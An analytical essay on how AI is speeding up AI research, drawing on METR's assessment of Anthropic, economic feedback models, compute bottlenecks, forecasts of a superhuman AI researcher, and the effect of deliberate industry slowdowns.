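The metrics are most useful in combination. Suppose the compute needed for a given score used to fall to a third each year and now falls to a ninth. Efficiency now improves as much in one year as it used to in two, and bigger training runs can't be the reason. AI is the most likely explanation if staff numbers and experiment compute have followed their old trends, but if experiment compute has grown tenfold more than usual, that growth may explain the whole speedup.

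Chan and colleagues think companies could track staff numbers, the division of compute and the share of spending fairly easily, and that outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Those totals would be of little use here because they would hide the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

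*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) adds a wish list of quantities that companies could measure and feasibly publish. It also distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities, since AI might get better at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work. A fall in the compute needed to reach a benchmark score could therefore overstate how much AI is helping with other work.

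Comparing teams would give more direct evidence of cause. If AI caused the rise, the areas of research where it helps most should have sped up most. METR saw staff estimates of uplift for each team and the history of efficiency gains in both initial training and reinforcement learning, so it may have been able to make a rough comparison. Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt, because a team making fast progress for other reasons might also receive more agents and more compute.

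Anthropic could reduce that doubt by choosing at random which teams get each new internal model first. A few weeks of earlier access would be too short to affect a finished model, but it might change how many successful experiments a team completes. Some teams would work more slowly during those weeks, which is a real drawback for a company competing with rivals.

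## What a measured speed-up implies for timelines

If an AI that could take over AI research was four years away at Anthropic's old pace, doubling that pace makes it two years away, and further acceleration could bring it much closer. METR's report is mostly evidence about the current pace. Forecasters rely on models to estimate how much progress is left before the milestone and how fast it will happen.

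### A simple feedback model

Wu and eight co-authors begin with a standard economic model of innovation. Its main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one measure, efficiency rose by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. Researchers have already used the easier ideas, so the next improvement is usually harder to find. But better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the searching. The balance between these effects depends on an elasticity, *ε*, the percentage by which the output of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1% and human labor and compute stay fixed:

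*ε* = *s* + *a* × *c*.

Here *s* is the direct effect of existing progress on research, *a* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and *c* is the effect of more capable AI on research. If *ε* is 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. If *ε* is below 1, the growth rate falls. If *ε* is above 1, the growth rate rises without extra people or chips, which Wu and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

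Suppose *s* is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the same team produces 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3 times as much improvement per month, but it would need to produce twice as much to keep the same percentage growth rate. If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6, feedback from AI adds 0.3 to *s*, so *ε* is 0.7. If AI is three times as useful to research, so that *c* is 1.8, feedback adds 0.9 and *ε* is 1.3.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*ε*) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

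| Doubling | *ε* = 0.7 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 15 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 22 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 28 | 12 | 5.2 |
| All five | 95 | 60 | 41 |

In the last column, the gaps between doublings shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many within 64 months. In reality, some input would run short first and *ε* would fall, though perhaps only after several very fast doublings.

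A company can double its pace even if *ε* is well below 1. Imagine that new agents double a team's research output once and then stop improving, while staff and compute keep growing as before. The team now uses up ideas faster, so its pace drifts back down. With *s* at 0.4, by the time its algorithms are twice as good as the old trend would have made them, the pace is only

2 × 2^(0.4−1) ≈ 1.3

times the old one. If efficiency used to grow 2.5 times a year, this takes about 15 months. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with any column of the table, and so with very different futures.

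### Estimates of the returns

Economists have found that *s* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Wu and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms that also find no self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback. Self-sustaining acceleration would then depend on whether AI's own contribution to research makes up the shortfall.

Their rough calculation suggests that acceleration was not sustaining itself as of September. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, and they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over five points, which used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, gains of 15% per point multiply productivity by 2, while gains of 9% multiply it by 1.5. So for acceleration to sustain itself,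 research productivity would have to double about as often as the time horizon does.

Anthropic's later staff polls do not change this much. Self-reported uplift rose from about 4 times for a model from April to 12 times in October. If Anthropic's models gained about 14 points on the company's own index in those six months, uplift rose by

3^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 8%

per point. This is only a rough check, because the two indexes use different scales and faster researchers do not speed up research by the same factor. But the polls probably exaggerate uplift, and they still imply a return well below 15%.

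The threshold is also stricter than it may sound, because it assumes that staff and compute stop growing. AI companies are adding both, so progress could speed up for some time at a return of 9%. Wu and colleagues also find that the return has been rising. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

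The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They estimate their own model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that *s* is below 1, which both sides can accept, but it does not show that *ε* is below 1, because *ε* also includes AI's help with the research.

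Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed along similar lines. Some expected automated research to speed itself up, and others expected it to run into bottlenecks. The workshop's report warned that new data might not settle the disagreement, because people with different assumptions could interpret the same early results as consistent with their own views.

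### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Lifland and colleagues take METR's doubling and its 80% share for AI at face value, which gives a starting AI multiplier of 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. They then estimate the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in six ways.

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace |
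| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff polls track real uplift |
| Extend Anthropic's automation chart | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate |
| Extend the gain in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | The gain itself keeps rising in a straight line |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone is enough for runaway progress |
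| Full model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 (median) | METR's estimate is right |

The straight-line method treats research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to try, as the last major obstacle. Suppose AI matched a median researcher in September 2026 and the best human researchers are three standard deviations above the median. If AI gained one standard deviation every four months, it would match the best researchers in September 2027. If it started one standard deviation lower, the date would be January 2028. If it started at the median but improved half as fast, the date would be September 2028.

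These numbers are illustrative, but the forecasters also inferred their starting value for taste rather than measuring it directly. In the full model, AI's taste in September 2026 typically matches a median researcher's because the simulations with that level of taste are the ones that reproduce METR's speed-up. Someone who thinks the speed-up came mostly from faster coding would put AI's taste lower and SAR later. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is some reason to do so.

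To filter the full model, the group runs many simulated futures and keeps those in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that level, so the February date comes from an unusual corner of the model. Filtering also treats METR's estimate as certain. If the model's 4% were a reasonable starting probability, and METR's report were ten times as likely to appear in a world with such a speed-up as in one without it, the probability would rise to only about 29%:

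0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.29.

The forecasters evidently trust the report more than their old model. That is defensible, since a model whose predictions differ this much from the report may be wrong, but the model's February date then deserves less trust too. When the group also requires AI's contribution to have been 1.2 times in May, the dates move later, because AI's effect grew even more abruptly in the typical simulation.

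The uplift-based method dates from August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they wanted an alternative to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to automate coding. They instead extrapolate uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. By this measure, the rise in Anthropic's polls from 4 to 12 is a rise from 3 to 11, or almost two doublings in six months.

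At that speed, uplift would reach 100 in about ten months and 1,000 in about 21. AI could therefore become able to replace researchers in August 2027 or July 2028, depending on how much uplift that requires, which we can't determine from the polls.

Kwa built a much simpler version of the group's model, with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, in February 2026 it predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. That prediction came out nine months before METR's assessment, so it is not a rebuttal of it, but it does show how much these models' predictions can change when their inputs change.

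### Todd's extrapolation

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that this research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. He used Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Lifland and colleagues get a similar date, but they also use Anthropic's automation data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

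The projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude led almost none of the research early in 2026 and 26% by August. The table shows that trend extended from an assumed 3% in January, both as a straight line and as an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

| Share of research that Claude leads | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
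| 50% | March 2027 | November 2026 |
| 90% | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 99% | Mid-2028 | December 2027 |

The S-curve gives dates close to Todd's. It suits a share that cannot exceed 100%, and many technologies have spread this way. But it is sensitive to the early data. If Claude led only 1% of the research in January, the curve reaches 99% in July 2027, five months sooner.

Anthropic's definition of "leads" includes human supervision, so 99% on this chart would not mean that Claude could do the research alone. The S-curve also depends on the remaining tasks being automated on schedule, but companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, and the rest could be much harder.

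### Compute for experiments

If agents multiply the number of ideas worth testing, research might soon be limited by the chips available for testing them. How much this matters depends on whether more or better thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with good judgment might skip nine bad experiments and run only the tenth.

The parameter *σ* used above for code and a researcher's other work can also describe labor and compute. With labor *L* and compute *C* measured relative to today, research speed is

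*Y* = (0.55 × *L*^*ρ* + 0.45 × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1 / (1 − *ρ*).

The weights come from Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which is the case where *σ* is 1. The table shows how much faster research goes if labor grows and compute does not.

| How easily labor replaces compute | 10 times the labor | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*σ* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With difficulty (*σ* = 0.7) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
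| Greenblatt's rule (*σ* = 1) | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| Easily (*σ* = 2) | 4.8 | 35 | No limit |

The last three rows are similar at ten times the labor, which is near what Anthropic's staff report, but differ enormously at a hundred times. Evidence that compute has not held Anthropic back so far is therefore a weak guide to whether it will once AI supplies most of the labor.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, which means a useful experiment needs more compute every year, the two became complements, as in the upper rows of the table. The data end before agents could do much research, so they cannot show what happens when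 labor grows far faster than compute.

AI companies' budgets offer some indirect evidence against a very low *σ*. If compute and labor were strong complements, these companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as chips became cheaper, but they don't seem to have done so.

Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 2.8-fold uplift makes software research 2.8 times as fast if experiment compute also grows 2.8-fold, but only 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. If software normally supplies half of all progress, overall progress becomes 1.9 times as fast with the extra compute, and AI alone accounts for about 42% of that acceleration. This fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. On this view, another large jump in uplift would have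 its full effect only with another large purchase of chips, which take longer to obtain than software.

### Training compute and data

Companies also need compute for the final training runs. Suppose that growth in these runs and software research each normally supply half of progress. If the runs stopped growing while software research continued at 2.8 times its old speed, the overall pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate. Wu and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute growth. They add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. If it still does, slower compute growth would also slow software research, and the overall pace would be below 1.4.

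*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes this further with a model in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research besides existing knowledge. In this model, as in the top row of the table above, a million extra AI researchers would add nothing unless they also had more chips.

Some researchers expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold models back, while others have argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage unlikely. Whether data runs short may depend on the field. A computer can generate and check large numbers of programming exercises, but good feedback on a research plan might take months and an expert's time.

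### Human judgment and the last few tasks

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. If the robot clears every branch below two meters overnight, the harvest jumps, but the next day people are back to picking the high branches at their usual speed. The harvest won't jump again until there is a taller robot.

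A burst of progress can come from agents working through a backlog of easy improvements, and such a burst is weak evidence of how fast progress will be the following year. Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. As quoted by Noahpinion, he says that AI made its recent advances in mathematics largely by working through easy problems with enormous persistence, and that AI research is similar enough for this to work there too. Progress need not slow down if the easy improvements also make AI capable of finding harder ones.

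Work that AI cannot do at all sets a firmer limit. If people must do a share *h* of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the uplift is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*).

The uplift stays below 1/*h*, however large *k* becomes. The last column of the table shows this ceiling converted into overall progress with Greenblatt's rule. The conversion assumes that there is no extra compute and that software normally supplies half of progress.

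| Share that people still do | Uplift if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Uplift if AI does the rest instantly | Highest overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 3.1 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 | 6.8 times |

Reducing the human share of research work from 5% to 1% adds more to the overall pace than reducing it from 50% to 20%. Progress could still be only about three times as fast as before when 95% of research is automated, even though someone who sees that figure might expect the explosion to have nearly begun. An extrapolation of Anthropic's chart is also least able to predict the difference between 95% and 99%.

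The table is also a problem for skeptics. If AI alone already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer, people can be doing at most about a fifth of the work at their old speed, unless extra compute made up the difference. If they were still doing a third or a half of it at that speed, that would already contradict METR's estimate.

The share of work that humans do can change, because companies can reorganize around a bottleneck. They might review routine code less strictly, or let agents run ten cheap experiments instead of having a person choose a good one. Both would speed up research but somewhat reduce quality or safety.

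### METR's twelve months

METR said, with low confidence, that it saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it said it also saw no strong diminishing returns, so it thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

METR's list of possible bottlenecks does not include human judgment, which many forecasters treat as the main remaining obstacle. METR may have counted it under algorithmic progress, but the redactions make that hard to tell. METR's statement also covers only the 12 months ending in autumn 2027. Several of the AI Futures Project's dates and the end of Todd's extrapolation fall later, so even a correct statement would not cover the full period of those forecasts.

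METR's view is still a reason to think a sudden stop in early 2027 is unlikely, because METR saw Anthropic's actual figures for compute and efficiency, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028.

### How far the date moves

METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 times or 3 times. The table shows how many months after November 2026 a milestone would arrive at each speed, depending on how far away it was at the old pace. In the rows where the pace doubles every year, it rises smoothly from its current level.

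| Distance at the old pace | Future pace | Now 1.3 times | Now 2 times | Now 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Constant | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | Doubles every year | 13 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 4 years | Constant | 37 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 4 years | Doubles every year | 20 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 8 years | Constant | 74 months | 48 months | 32 months |
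| 8 years | Doubles every year | 29 months | 23 months | 18 months |

The AI Futures Project's straight-line projection puts SAR in July or September 2027, eight to ten months from now. The projection has progress running at about twice the old pace, so it implies that SAR would be less than two years away at the old pace. A reader who accepts METR's finding that the pace has doubled, but thinks SAR was eight years away at the old pace, would now expect it in four years, in November 2030.

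If acceleration compounds, the arrival date of SAR depends less on how far away it is now. If SAR would take eight years without a speed-up rather than two, a constant doubled pace puts its arrival three years later, but a pace that doubles every year puts it only 14 months later. The value of *ε* therefore matters a lot to people with long timelines. Those who already think SAR is close would expect it by the end of 2027 either way.

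The table does not cover a speed-up that fades. If the speed-up came from a backlog of easy improvements and progress returned to its old rate after six months, a milestone four years away would arrive in three and a half years instead of two.

### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

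A complete six-month halt would delay a milestone by about six months. A limit on speed could delay it much longer, especially if progress would otherwise compound. For example, if progress is now twice as fast and the pace doubles every year, a milestone four years away at the old pace would arrive in 15 months without a slowdown.

| Return to the old pace begins | Milestone arrives after | Delay |
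|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 months | None |
| After 12 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| After 6 months | 40 months | 25 months |

Waiting six months to act reduces the resulting delay by 15 months, because so much of the progress happens in those six months. If acceleration gradually stops on its own, acting early gains less, though the slowdown also sacrifices less progress.

How to enforce a slower pace depends on which research input matters. Tadepalli's argument supports limits on the compute companies use for research. Under Greenblatt's rule, halving experiment compute would cut the speed of software research by 27%, which would take Anthropic from 1.9 times its old pace to about 1.5. If compute and labor are stronger complements than the rule assumes, a compute limit would slow research more, and agents could do less to make up for the lost compute.

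A slowdown at one company would delay an industry milestone only until a rival reached it. If the rival is six months behind and keeps its pace, an indefinite pause by the leader delays the milestone by at most six months.
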